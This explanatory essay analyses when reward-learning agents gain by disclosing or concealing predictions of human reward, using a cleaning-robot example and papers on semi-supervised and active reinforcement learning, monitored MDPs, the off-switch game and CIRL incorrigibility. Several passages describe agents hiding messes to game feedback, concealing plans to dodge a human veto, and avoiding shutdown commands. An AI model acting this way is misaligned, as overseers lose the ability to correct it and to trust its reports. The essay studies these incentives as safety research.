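# Incentives for reward-learning agents to reveal or conceal their predictions of human reward

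## Semi-supervised reward learning and the claim that it makes agents open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, and the computer supplies it automatically at every step. Most work that people would like a machine to do has no score, so somebody has to judge the result, which takes time and often money.

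A reward-learning agent copes with the shortage of human evaluations by learning to predict them. It uses a limited number of evaluations to estimate how good people would find a given behaviour, and it may ask for more to improve the estimate. It therefore has information its users would like to have, namely how it expects them to judge its work and how sure it is of that prediction. Does the agent gain by sharing this information or by withholding it? In 2016, AI safety researchers gave a hopeful first answer, suggesting that an agent that rarely sees its true reward has a reason to communicate and be transparent.

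### The cleaning robot and two kinds of feedback

The running example, a robot that cleans an office, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The designers want the robot to maximise something like the happiness of a user who has spent a few hours checking the result in detail. This quantity, the *human reward*, is how good the human would judge the robot's behaviour to be after a full and careful evaluation. One evening's cleaning is an episode. A *label* is an observation of the human reward for one episode, which only the full evaluation can provide.

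Nobody has a few hours to spare after every evening's cleaning, so the designers fall back on *cheap feedback*, meaning a quick reaction or answer that is informative about the human reward but can be wrong. Examples are whether the user looks pleased on walking in and whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but these signals can miss its mistakes. If it threw out something that a person wanted, this may come to light only when somebody asks around the office. Worse, if the designers train the robot only on this feedback, it may learn to improve the signal at the expense of the work. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and so covers the messes with something it cannot see through, or hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones.

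Semi-supervised reinforcement learning reduces how often an agent's training requires a judgement that is hard to obtain. Amodei and colleagues define it as ordinary reinforcement learning except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the episodes (or of the individual time steps). Its performance still counts on all of them. Otherwise, a robot that could tell when an inspection was due would lose nothing by slacking the rest of the time.

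The labelled episodes can be chosen at random, or the agent can request labels for the episodes it expects to learn most from. Amodei and colleagues find the second, "active" version more interesting, and they also allow for mixtures of the two. In the active version, the agent should limit both its requests and its total training time. The crudest solution learns only from the labelled episodes and ignores the rest, which is generally very slow. A good solution would learn almost as fast and as robustly as if every episode were labelled.

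This definition draws heavily on an informal 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. The essay also suggests comparing algorithms by a score equal to the number of episodes the algorithm runs through plus 1,000 times the number of labels.

score = episodes + 1,000 × labels

The algorithm with the lower score wins. Suppose one algorithm masters the office in 20,000 evenings of simulated cleaning and uses a label for each. Its score is 20,000 + 20,000,000, or 20,020,000. Another needs 100,000 evenings but only 200 labels, so it scores 100,000 + 200,000, or 300,000, and wins despite practising five times as long. Because each label adds as much to the score as 1,000 evenings, using an extra label lowers the score only if it saves more than 1,000 evenings of practice. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to get information from other sources, including the user's passing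 remarks.

Robotics research uses the same name for a related problem. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* considers a robot that could keep learning after deployment, but whose reward is often hard to measure there. The reward might depend on the unknown position of an object or on the user's emotional state.

### How a reward model fills in the missing labels

Suppose the office manager has carried out thirty full evaluations. Each gives the robot a record of the evening (floors, bins, desks, what went into the rubbish) paired with the human reward for it. A learning program fits a function to the thirty pairs. This function is the *reward model*, the agent's learned estimate of the human reward for a given behaviour. Given the record of an unlabelled evening, the reward model returns a *prediction*, say 7 out of 10, and the robot trains on the 7 as if the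 manager had awarded it.

Predicted rewards deserve less trust than observed ones, so Amodei and colleagues suggest giving predictions less weight or attaching an uncertainty estimate to them. A prediction's *plausibility* is the probability the agent assigns to it being right. A robot that looked only at the predicted reward would treat a seven out of ten with a plausibility of 95 percent the same as one with a plausibility of 30 percent, even though it considers the first more likely to be right.

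Supervised reward learning trains the reward model on the labelled episodes alone, and the model then scores all the others. Semi-supervised reward learning also uses the unlabelled episodes, to reach a good reward model sooner. Unlabelled episodes can also teach the robot what its actions lead to, for instance that a wet mop leaves a wet floor, and this requires no reward model. In active reward learning, the robot chooses which episodes to ask about. It might request the reward for a striking one, such as the evening it moved the filing cabinets. Active learning matters for openness because the robot's own conduct affects what feedback it gets and how good that feedback is. If the designers collected all the feedback in advance, nothing the robot does or tells anyone can change it.

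Success in semi-supervised reinforcement learning depends largely on finding stand-ins for the label that are easier to obtain and learning when to trust them. Amodei and colleagues sketch how a cleaning robot might do this. It first learns that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a very useful approximation to the detailed evaluation. Later it learns that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as useful. Using both, it could learn to clean well from extremely few full evaluations. They also describe a toy version with Atari video games, in which the agent sees its true score only a few times and otherwise has to rely on the score displayed on the screen. An experimenter can then let the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, or make it pause the game to see any score. The robot could likewise tamper with the user's impression or go to some trouble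 to obtain it.

Researchers have continued to use the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using a reward learned from people's comparisons of pairs of short clips. They needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made the approach the basis of a research programme for building agents that behave as their users intend. In that programme, the user's feedback trains a reward model, which supplies the rewards that train the agent.

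### The claim and the mess under the rug

Amodei and colleagues write that semi-supervised reinforcement learning with a reliable but sparse measure of true approval "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent", because the agent will seek as much easily obtained feedback as it can get about whether its decisions will eventually earn a high reward. Christiano's essay also discusses communication and transparency in general terms.

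The paper gives the example of a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug. Suppose the robot cleans the office on eighty evenings out of a hundred and leaves a mess on the other twenty. If it leaves the mess in plain view, the user's quick answer is "clean" on the eighty good evenings and "not clean" on the twenty bad ones. These answers match what full evaluations would have found, so the robot can use them in place of labels on all hundred evenings. If the robot instead hides the mess under the rug, the user says "clean" every evening. The answers then carry no information about which evenings went well, and if the robot still needs that information, it has to request more full evaluations, which are more burdensome than quick answers.

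Hiding the mess under the rug also gains the robot nothing, because the user's reaction is only evidence about the reward. A full evaluation would find the mess, and the human reward for that evening is low whether or not anyone carries out the evaluation. The robot has therefore spoiled a readily available source of information without gaining any reward. If its designers instead trained it directly on the user's reaction, the user's pleased look would itself be the reward, and the robot would have an incentive to hide messes under the rug.

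Amodei and colleagues offer one example and no proof or experiment, so their "may" is appropriate. The word "reliable" also matters, because the example works only if the careful evaluation finds what is under the rug. The passage comes from a paper meant to suggest research directions.

The 2016 claim is also less specific than the one that would matter most to a user, which is that the robot will say what reward it predicts. "Communication and transparency" covers at least three kinds of conduct. The robot can leave the mess where the user will see it, ask whether the room is clean, or report what its reward model contains: "I expect that you would give tonight's work 7 out of 10 if you went through it properly, I put the chance that I am right at about 60 percent, and my main doubt is whether you wanted the papers I threw away." Telling the human a prediction, its plausibility, or both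 is *disclosure*. Withholding or misstating them is *concealment*. The rug example concerns the first kind of conduct, and the remark about easily obtained feedback concerns the second. The argument for disclosure needs a further step, because a robot can avoid distorting the user's reaction, and ask for that reaction every evening, without ever mentioning what it expects the reaction to be.

The robot might get better feedback from quick checks by saying where it is uncertain. If it tells the user that it is unsure about the papers, the user can check them, and a ten-second glance at the right pile could be nearly as informative as a long inspection. But a user who hears "7 out of 10" before looking may just agree, and then the robot has learned nothing. Neither possibility comes up in the passage about the rug.

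### Incentives and habits

The claim is about incentives. An agent has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the expected value of the objective that the agent maximises, whether or not the agent has any wishes or motives. Suppose that on a bad evening the robot can either hide the mess or leave it in view. Hiding it brings a quick reaction of 9 but would bring 2 in a full evaluation. Leaving it in view brings 4 on both counts, because the user at least knows what there is to clear up. A robot that maximises the quick reaction has an incentive to hide the mess (9 against 4), while one that maximises the human reward has an incentive to leave it in view (4 against 2), although the office, the rug and the available actions are the same in both cases.

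An agent's habits can differ from what its objective favours, because training reinforces whatever behaviour happened to come before good results. A robot that happened to express doubts before getting good results may keep expressing them when nobody benefits. A robot that never tried asking a question will not discover how much it would gain from asking. This makes the 2016 claim harder to test than it looks. A trained system that keeps its predictions to itself has not refuted the claim, because its training may have failed to find the better policy. A system that volunteers its predictions may be doing so out of a habit that its objective does not support.

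### Paying to see the reward

A more exact version of the active setting, called active reinforcement learning, followed within the year. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016), the agent chooses an action at every step and also chooses whether to pay a fixed price to see the reward for it. Such a request, whether for a label or for cheap feedback, is a *query*, and its price is the query cost, c. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) opens with a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but standard methods have no way to account for this.

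In their notation the agent picks an ordinary action a and sets a switch i at each time step t. With i at 1 it pays c and sees the reward. With i at 0 it pays nothing and sees nothing. The total over a run of T steps is

Return = Σ [ R(s_t, a_t) − i_t × c ], summed from t = 0 to T

where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t. The first term has no switch in front of it. Rewards that the agent never saw count in full, which is the rule from semi-supervised reinforcement learning again.

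Suppose the robot cleans on ten evenings, with a human reward between 0 and 1 for each and a query cost of 0.5. On the first evening it tries a harsh cleaning fluid, queries the human and learns that the reward was 0.4. On the second it tries a mild fluid, queries again and learns that the reward was 0.9. It then uses the mild fluid for the remaining eight evenings without querying. The rewards add up to 0.4 + 0.9 + 7.2 = 8.5, and subtracting 1.0 for the two queries gives a return of 7.5, although the robot has observed only 1.3 of the 8.5. If it had used the harsh fluid for the last eight evenings instead, its return would have been 3.5.

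According to Krueger and colleagues, such an agent should ask whenever the value of information, the rise in expected reward from being able to act on the answer, exceeds the query cost. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among the same few options of unknown quality, like the robot with its cleaning fluids. The best strategy there is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query reaches the next step with the same knowledge and less time to use an answer, so asking is even less worthwhile than before. Some rewards are never worth asking about, because no decision could avoid the situations that produce them. Every game of chess, for example, passes through the starting position exactly once, so knowing the reward for that position cannot help the agent choose a move. The agent therefore has an incentive to ask for feedback only on rewards that could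 affect its decisions.

Deciding when to ask is also difficult. In the worst case, the loss from imperfect choices in a bandit problem grows with the square root of the number of rounds n when the agent can see rewards without penalty, and with n to the power 2/3 when each query carries a penalty. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 rounds that is 100 without the penalty and about 464 with it. A short-sighted agent stops asking too early, because one more answer usually wouldn't change which option it thinks is best, so it judges the answer worthless. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that looks further ahead. The agent estimates how many answers in a row it would need to change its mind, multiplies that number by the penalty per query, and keeps asking while the product is below a tunable multiple of the expected loss from settling now.

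They tested it on bandits over 10,000 rounds at query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance held up better as the cost changed. They also ran several methods for 4,096 episodes in small artificial worlds of linked states, with query costs of 1 and 10. Methods that valued each piece of reward information separately did best in a world full of unavoidable states, where they saved their queries for the fork at the end. In a plain chain of ten states, methods that simulated whole querying strategies did best, and never querying did remarkably well when queries were expensive. The authors say that these results are not a rigorous evaluation.

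The follow-up by Schulze and Evans is more telling because it separates the agent's incentives from its habits. They show that several standard ways of exploring, applied naively, can produce an agent that never queries. One is optimism, in which the agent replaces every uncertain reward with a hopeful guess and plans as though the guess were true, so it has no reason to ask. Another is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the total reward that each action leads to. Its estimate for cleaning the floor and asking about it is always lower by c than its estimate for cleaning the floor without asking, because the estimate leaves out the value of what the answer would teach. The same is true of every action, so the agent learns never to ask, even though its objective favours some queries.

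An agent can do better by simulating possible futures, including ones in which it has learned something. Schulze and Evans adapted an existing planner of this kind, BAMCP, but found a circular problem. It would query only if its simulations showed a benefit, which required the simulated agent to use the answers well. But the simulated agent had learned too little from real queries to do that. Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn within the simulation. On a two-option bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, where each query reduced the return by 0.5, BAMCP++ came near the best achievable return once there were more than about 15 trials, while BAMCP stayed closer to random choice. Even so, with 15 trials left, BAMCP++ still wrongly rated not querying above querying after 100,000 simulations, because a query is worthwhile only if the agent plays almost flawlessly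 afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

On 25 randomly generated problems with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned an average return of 60.2. A simple rule that queries every action the first few times the agent takes it earned 55.7, and a rule of thumb from Krueger and colleagues earned 48.5. In the largest test, a ten-state problem over 50 episodes, the simple rule beat BAMCP++ by 42.9 to 32.9, because BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations to cover a much larger tree of possibilities. These problems are tiny, but they suggest that an agent can have an incentive to seek feedback and still not seek it, because it can't plan far enough ahead to see how useful the feedback would be.

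### When no payment will reveal the reward

Active reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always see its reward if it asks. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, including its situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The paper adds a second such process, the monitor, which governs whether the agent sees its reward. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. When the owner goes out or a sensor fails, the robot doesn't see its reward. If it spills water on the floor while the house is empty, it still earns a negative reward, even though it doesn't see it.

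The agent maximises the sum of the environment's rewards, whether or not it sees them, and a separate monitor reward, which can penalise it for getting feedback. To see its reward, it may have to wait until its owner is home, experiment in a room with good sensors, or switch on a device. Parisi and colleagues say explicitly that such a robot should not take silence for approval or conclude that avoiding or breaking the sensors is an effective way to escape criticism. Their objective removes the reward for avoiding or breaking the sensors, just as the 2016 objective removes the reward for using the rug.

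Whether a learning algorithm follows the objective again depends on the algorithm's details. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see what coins are worth only after pushing a button that turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assigns the same high value to the small coin and the large coin, so it takes the small one because it is nearer. It has no reason to push the button, but it must first take this seemingly suboptimal action to find the best policy.

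Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent explore until it has seen the rewards it can see, and then assume the worst about the rest. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts it rules out the third path, even if the treasure is there. Their algorithm learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen benchmark tasks, and they proved the first bound on how much experience an agent needs in this setting. The bound relies on an assumption Parisi and colleagues had introduced earlier, that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. A user who glances at a room and misses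 the mess under the rug is not truthful in this sense, so the theorem covers labels but not casual feedback like this.

A reward model lets the agent make an informed guess about rewards it cannot see, whereas Kazemipour and colleagues have it assume the worst. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a simulated plant-watering robot, which earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. The network learned from places where the robot could see its reward and predicted rewards for places where it could not. The robot came close to the best possible behaviour in some environments that count as unsolvable for an agent that only keeps a table of rewards. Agents that treated a missing reward as zero, which hides the penalty for watering a wet plant, or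 that ignored experience with no visible reward could end up with worse policies. But the reward model could also apply what it had learned to places where it did not hold. For example, an office robot might learn under supervision that people like loose paper to be cleared away, and then clear out an archive that nobody was watching.

They address this by making the agent cautious. It trains several reward models at once, and disagreement among them shows where it has too little data. It then draws N of these models at a time and improves its behaviour according to the average reward predicted by the k most pessimistic. The smaller k is relative to N, the more careful the agent becomes in unfamiliar situations.

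The spread among those models measures plausibility, which a user would like to hear about, but the agent uses it only to plan. None of the formal models described here lets the agent tell anyone its predictions. In active reinforcement learning, the agent can give up some reward to get an answer, but what it has told anyone beforehand affects neither the answer nor the amount of reward it gives up. If the agent could also send a message that had no effect on rewards or feedback, sending it would not change the return. By the definition above, the agent would then have no incentive to disclose or conceal its predictions. An incentive can arise only if hearing the prediction leads the human to give different feedback or do something else that changes the reward.

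## The argument for disclosure, premise by premise

The mess under the rug gives an agent a reason not to spoil its feedback, but no reason to volunteer a prediction. An argument for disclosure also has to cover what the human does on hearing the prediction. It needs five premises:

1. The agent maximises the human reward on every episode, whether or not anyone observes it.
2. The agent is uncertain about that reward.
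3. Cheap feedback is informative about the reward, and the agent models it correctly, so it knows how often such an answer is wrong.
4. The human answers more accurately after seeing the agent's prediction and its plausibility.
5. Disclosure costs less than it gains.

If all five premises hold, the agent has an incentive to disclose. Because every episode counts, the agent gains from avoiding bad plans. It can't do this alone because it is unsure which plans are bad, but it can ask the human, and it knows how far to trust the reply. If the human replies more accurately after hearing the agent's prediction, the agent does better by giving the prediction first, as long as it gains more from the better reply than it loses by giving the prediction.

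The argument applies only to predictions made before a decision. Once the robot has made its last choice, a person's answer can't change what it does, so it gains nothing by revealing how it expects its work to score, though the user might still want to know.

### What an answer is worth

In the formula for the value of information, E stands for the average over the answers the agent might hear:

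Value of information = E[ best expected reward given the answer ] − best expected reward without it

Suppose the office robot is deciding whether to clear out a storage cupboard. Clearing it (plan A) is worth +10 if the papers inside are rubbish and −20 if somebody needs them. The robot assigns these two cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Leaving the cupboard alone (plan B) is worth 0. Without further information, plan A has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot picks plan B and gets 0.

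The robot could also ask the manager. If she glances in from the doorway without knowing about the robot's doubts, she answers correctly with probability 0.7, whether or not the papers are rubbish. The robot clears the cupboard if she says yes and leaves it if she says no. She correctly says yes with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and wrongly says yes with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the expected reward is 0.42 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 1.8. Without her answer the robot would get 0, so her answer is worth 1.8.

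Now suppose the robot first tells her that it thinks there is a 60 percent chance an empty cupboard will please her, and that it is unsure because of the blue folders on the bottom shelf. She looks at the folders and then answers correctly with probability 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.57 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 5.3.

If a query costs 2, the robot loses 0.2 on average by asking without disclosure and gains 3.3 by asking with it, so it asks only if it discloses. Disclosure makes the answer worth 3.5 more, but the robot gains only 3.3 from disclosing, because without disclosure it would not ask and would get 0 rather than −0.2. Disclosing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 3.3. If a query costs 1, the robot would ask either way and would gain the full 3.5 from disclosing. If a query costs 6, it would never ask and would gain nothing from disclosing.

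An answer about the cupboard is worth at most 6, which is the value of an answer that is always right. Krueger and colleagues used this maximum, called the value of perfect information, in their rules of thumb that value each piece of reward information separately. They left the value of an imperfect answer for later work. A robot that used the maximum here would give up 2 for an answer worth 1.8. It would also find no gain in disclosure, because its estimate of 6 does not depend on the manager's accuracy.

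### Blackwell's ordering

One premise is that a better answer is always worth at least as much to the agent as a worse one. The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard treatment in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment is anything that yields a signal about an unknown fact, including a question to the manager. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every way of scoring losses, any expected loss that a person can achieve with the second is also achievable with the first.

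Garbling a signal means adding noise that doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose the robot has the manager's answer, which is right 95 percent of the time, and reverses it at random 5 times in 18. The result is right exactly 70 percent of the time. A robot with the better answer can therefore always turn it into the worse one and act on that, so it can't be worse off with the better answer, whatever the cupboard contains and whatever the stakes are. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* states that, for anyone who starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, the more informative signal leads to an expected loss no higher than the less informative one does.

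QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ordering through the beliefs a signal produces. A more informative signal spreads them further apart. After the 70 percent answer, the robot's probability that the papers are rubbish moves from 0.6 to either 0.78 or 0.39. After the 95 percent answer, it moves to either 0.97 or 0.07. Both pairs average 0.6 when weighted by how often each answer comes, but only a belief far from 0.6 can justify a confident choice.

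This guarantee applies to a single decision-maker who is free to ignore the signal, and does not cover cases where a second party reacts to what the first one reveals. Many pairs of signals also cannot be ranked, because each is better for some decisions.

That second limit affects the fourth premise. Suppose that hearing the prediction makes the manager more willing to say yes, so that she now says yes in 95 percent of the cases where the papers are rubbish and 50 percent of those where somebody needs them. She is right 77 percent of the time instead of 70, yet her answer is worth 1.7 to the robot instead of 1.8, because the mistakes she has added are the more harmful kind. If the loss from wrongly emptying the cupboard were 10 instead of 20, the same change in her answers would raise their value from 1.0 to 1.7. "More accurately" therefore has to mean more useful for the decision, which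 a higher share of right answers does not ensure.

An agent can even learn more from a teacher who makes more mistakes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that learns a reward function from people's choices between two options and decides which person to ask. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the better option, so their choices never show how much better it is. If a teacher sometimes confuses options of similar value, the agent can work out the size of the gap over many questions from how often they pick each option. With the rationality parameter in the paper's formula set to 1, such a teacher picks the better option 55 percent of the time when the gap in reward is 0.2 and 88 percent of the time when it is 2. The size of the gap matters because the decision about the cupboard depends on how much better one option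 is, as well as on which is better. However, the paper's agent knows each teacher's error rate in advance, which is a lot to assume in an office.

### What fails without each premise

If the robot maximises the manager's reaction instead of the human reward, knowing that the papers matter helps it only if that knowledge affects the reaction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives conditions under which training on what the human observes selects a policy that hides error messages. Likewise, a robot that counted only the evenings when somebody inspected its work would have no use for information about the other evenings.

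A result close to the argument for disclosure shows what uncertainty contributes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows exactly the plans that are good for her. Then announcing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. The robot's incentive to announce is the smaller of two quantities:

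Incentive = min( expected gain from the good cases, expected loss from the bad cases )

For the cupboard, these are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the incentive is 6, which equals the value of a perfect answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value.

The robot in this game announces a plan rather than a prediction. The rational human already knows what the plan is worth to her, so she would learn nothing useful from hearing that the robot expects a +10 with 60 percent plausibility. The theorem supports asking for permission, but the argument for disclosing predictions also requires a human who can use the information.

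The incentive shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has nothing to gain from a rational human's decision, and it expects to lose by deferring to anyone who might err. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes uncertainty about the goal central to the design of systems that seek supervision. Much AI research leaves this uncertainty out. If an agent can't learn anything more about its reward, it can replace all the rewards it considers possible with their average and behave exactly as before, and many methods take this for granted.

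The incentive to disclose also shrinks as the robot learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and is free to disobey them. As it learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It served her preferences better than a robot that always obeyed. By the same reasoning, a robot that has learned the manager's tastes well will have little reason to tell her its predictions, which is harmless if it has learned her tastes correctly.

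Uninformative feedback removes the incentive however uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human's choice is unrelated to the value of the plan, like a lightning strike that happens to cut the power, waiting for it never beats the better of the other two options. Their own example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. For a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, they derive

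Incentive = σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

where μ is the plan's expected value and σ² the variance of the robot's beliefs about it. S measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as it gets better, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A large σ² makes the robot defer. A strong opinion (a large |μ|) and a human who overrules it often make the robot act alone, unless her decisions follow the plan's value closely enough to compensate.

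The robot also needs a correct model of the human's mistakes. If the informed manager is right 95 percent of the time but the robot assumes 60, it values her answer at 0.4 when the answer is worth 5.3, so it never asks. If she is right only 55 percent of the time and the robot assumes 95, it gives up 2 to get her answer, follows it, and ends up at −2.3 on average. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong estimate of the human's error rate can change what an otherwise optimal robot does. For disclosure, the model must also include the effect of what the robot tells the manager on her accuracy. A robot that assumes she is right 70 percent of the time regardless will see no reason to tell her anything.

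Whether people answer better after seeing a prediction is an empirical question. Suppose the manager agrees with any prediction she hears. At a query cost of 1, asking without disclosure gains the robot 0.8. If the robot first tells her that it expects her to like an empty cupboard, she will always say yes, so her answer is worth nothing. The robot would then have an incentive to conceal its prediction, even though it shares her goal.

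Disclosure takes the manager's time, and her response may lower the reward. These drawbacks matter most for small decisions. If the cupboard were worth +1 or −2 instead of +10 or −20, even the informed answer would be worth only 0.53. With 2 deducted per query, the robot would neither ask nor disclose. Most of an evening's decisions are probably this small.

### A robot that is too sure

Now suppose the robot thinks plan A has a 0.98 probability of being good. Clearing the cupboard has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. A perfect answer would raise this to 9.8, because the robot would no longer clear the cupboard in the 2 percent of cases where somebody needs the papers. The answer is therefore worth 0.4, which is less than the query cost of 2. The robot doesn't ask, so it gains nothing by disclosing its prediction to get a better answer.

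An answer from the manager that is right 95 percent of the time has no value to this robot, even if getting it takes no effort. If she walks past and says no, the robot's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.72. That is still above two thirds, the point at which clearing the cupboard breaks even, so the robot clears it anyway.

| Robot's probability that plan A is good | Worth of an answer right 70% of the time | Worth of an answer right 95% of the time | Worth of a perfect answer |
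|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

At a query cost of 2, a robot that can disclose for free discloses and asks when its probability is between about 0.29 and 0.87. A robot that cannot disclose asks only between about 0.62 and 0.71. Disclosure makes asking worthwhile over a much wider range, but still not when the robot is extremely confident in either direction.

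These figures don't depend on whether the robot's probability is right. If 98 out of 100 such cupboards really do hold rubbish, saying nothing is the best policy. If only 60 do, the robot loses 2 on average for every cupboard it clears, when it could have gained 3.3 by disclosing its prediction and asking. The robot stays silent in both cases, so the manager can't tell from its silence whether its probability is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent too confident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

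Overconfidence can also give the robot an incentive to conceal its plan. Suppose the manager can forbid the robot to clear the cupboard, but only if it announces the plan first. The robot calculates that announcing it to a manager who is right 95 percent of the time would lower the expected reward from 9.4 to 9.29, because she would block a good plan more often than a bad one. If she is right 70 percent of the time, the expected reward falls to 6.74. The robot therefore expects to do better by not mentioning the plan. But if the true probability that the plan is good is 0.6, a veto with 95 percent accuracy would raise the average reward from −2 to 5.3.

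### Carey's objection and the best reply to it

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) made this problem precise for shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot maximises a human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Carey let the robot's version of the reward contain a mistake.

In his game, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, the robot's reward function has a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. This robot calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the human orders. In 5 percent of games the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's average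 reward is negative whatever she orders.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can order the safe path, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and average 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where it would receive the command, it will take that route. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for shutting down. A large reward made even a correctly working robot switch itself off. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received worked when avoiding the switch slightly reduced the robot's total reward, but failed when avoiding it slightly increased that total.

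The faulty robot is uncertain about θ throughout, so it satisfies a loose reading of the second premise. Its uncertainty doesn't help, because the risky path comes out ahead under every possibility it considers. The premise must therefore also require the robot to give enough probability to the truth, or to something close to it, for an answer to be able to change its plan. Carey notes that the earlier theorems assume the robot has the correct probabilities for the human's reward given what it has observed. His worked case is a sign error, but he says that trivial changes would produce the same trouble with a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities). The robot with the 0.98 is a small example of a wrong prior.

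The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about robots that decide for themselves how to respond to a shutdown command. Milli and colleagues argued that this is a feature, while Carey argued that it is a bug. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) list conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it should: the agent knows the human's values from what it has observed, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what the human has seen, and the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. They add that such assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

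The best reply to Carey's example is to accept it and change how designers specify a robot's uncertainty. Milli and colleagues had already tested robots with incorrect lists of the features a human might care about. When the list included irrelevant extra features, the robot deferred more than with the correct list but still eventually obtained as much reward as possible. When features were missing, it deferred too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, a robot whose list includes reasons to keep old papers will ask about them more often than one whose list includes only dust.

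They also suggest acting on a maximum likelihood estimate, which takes the preferences that best explain the human's orders and ignores the prior, so a wrong prior can't mislead the robot. Such a robot almost always follows the human's first order, refusing only if no preferences it can represent would explain that order. This gives a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks what share of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is clearly below 100 percent, something is probably missing from its model, and it keeps obeying after the trial. In their simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

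Carey answered that such a test catches only the errors it checks for. Suppose the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees the human repeatedly choose the good action, judges its predictions perfect, and passes the test, but then performs the bad action every time.

Labels that the robot doesn't choose are a further defence. Suppose its 0.98 estimate rests on 50 earlier cupboards, 49 of which held rubbish. The designers then fully evaluate 30 cupboards picked at random and find rubbish in 18. Pooling the two sets gives 67 out of 80, or about 0.84. At that level the manager's 95 percent answer is worth about 2.7, so the robot has an incentive to disclose and ask again. It would never have requested these labels itself, because it expected to learn almost nothing from them. This is a reason to mix some randomly chosen labels into active learning.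 But it works only if the robot can represent what the labels show. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a robot whose model omits something people care about can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

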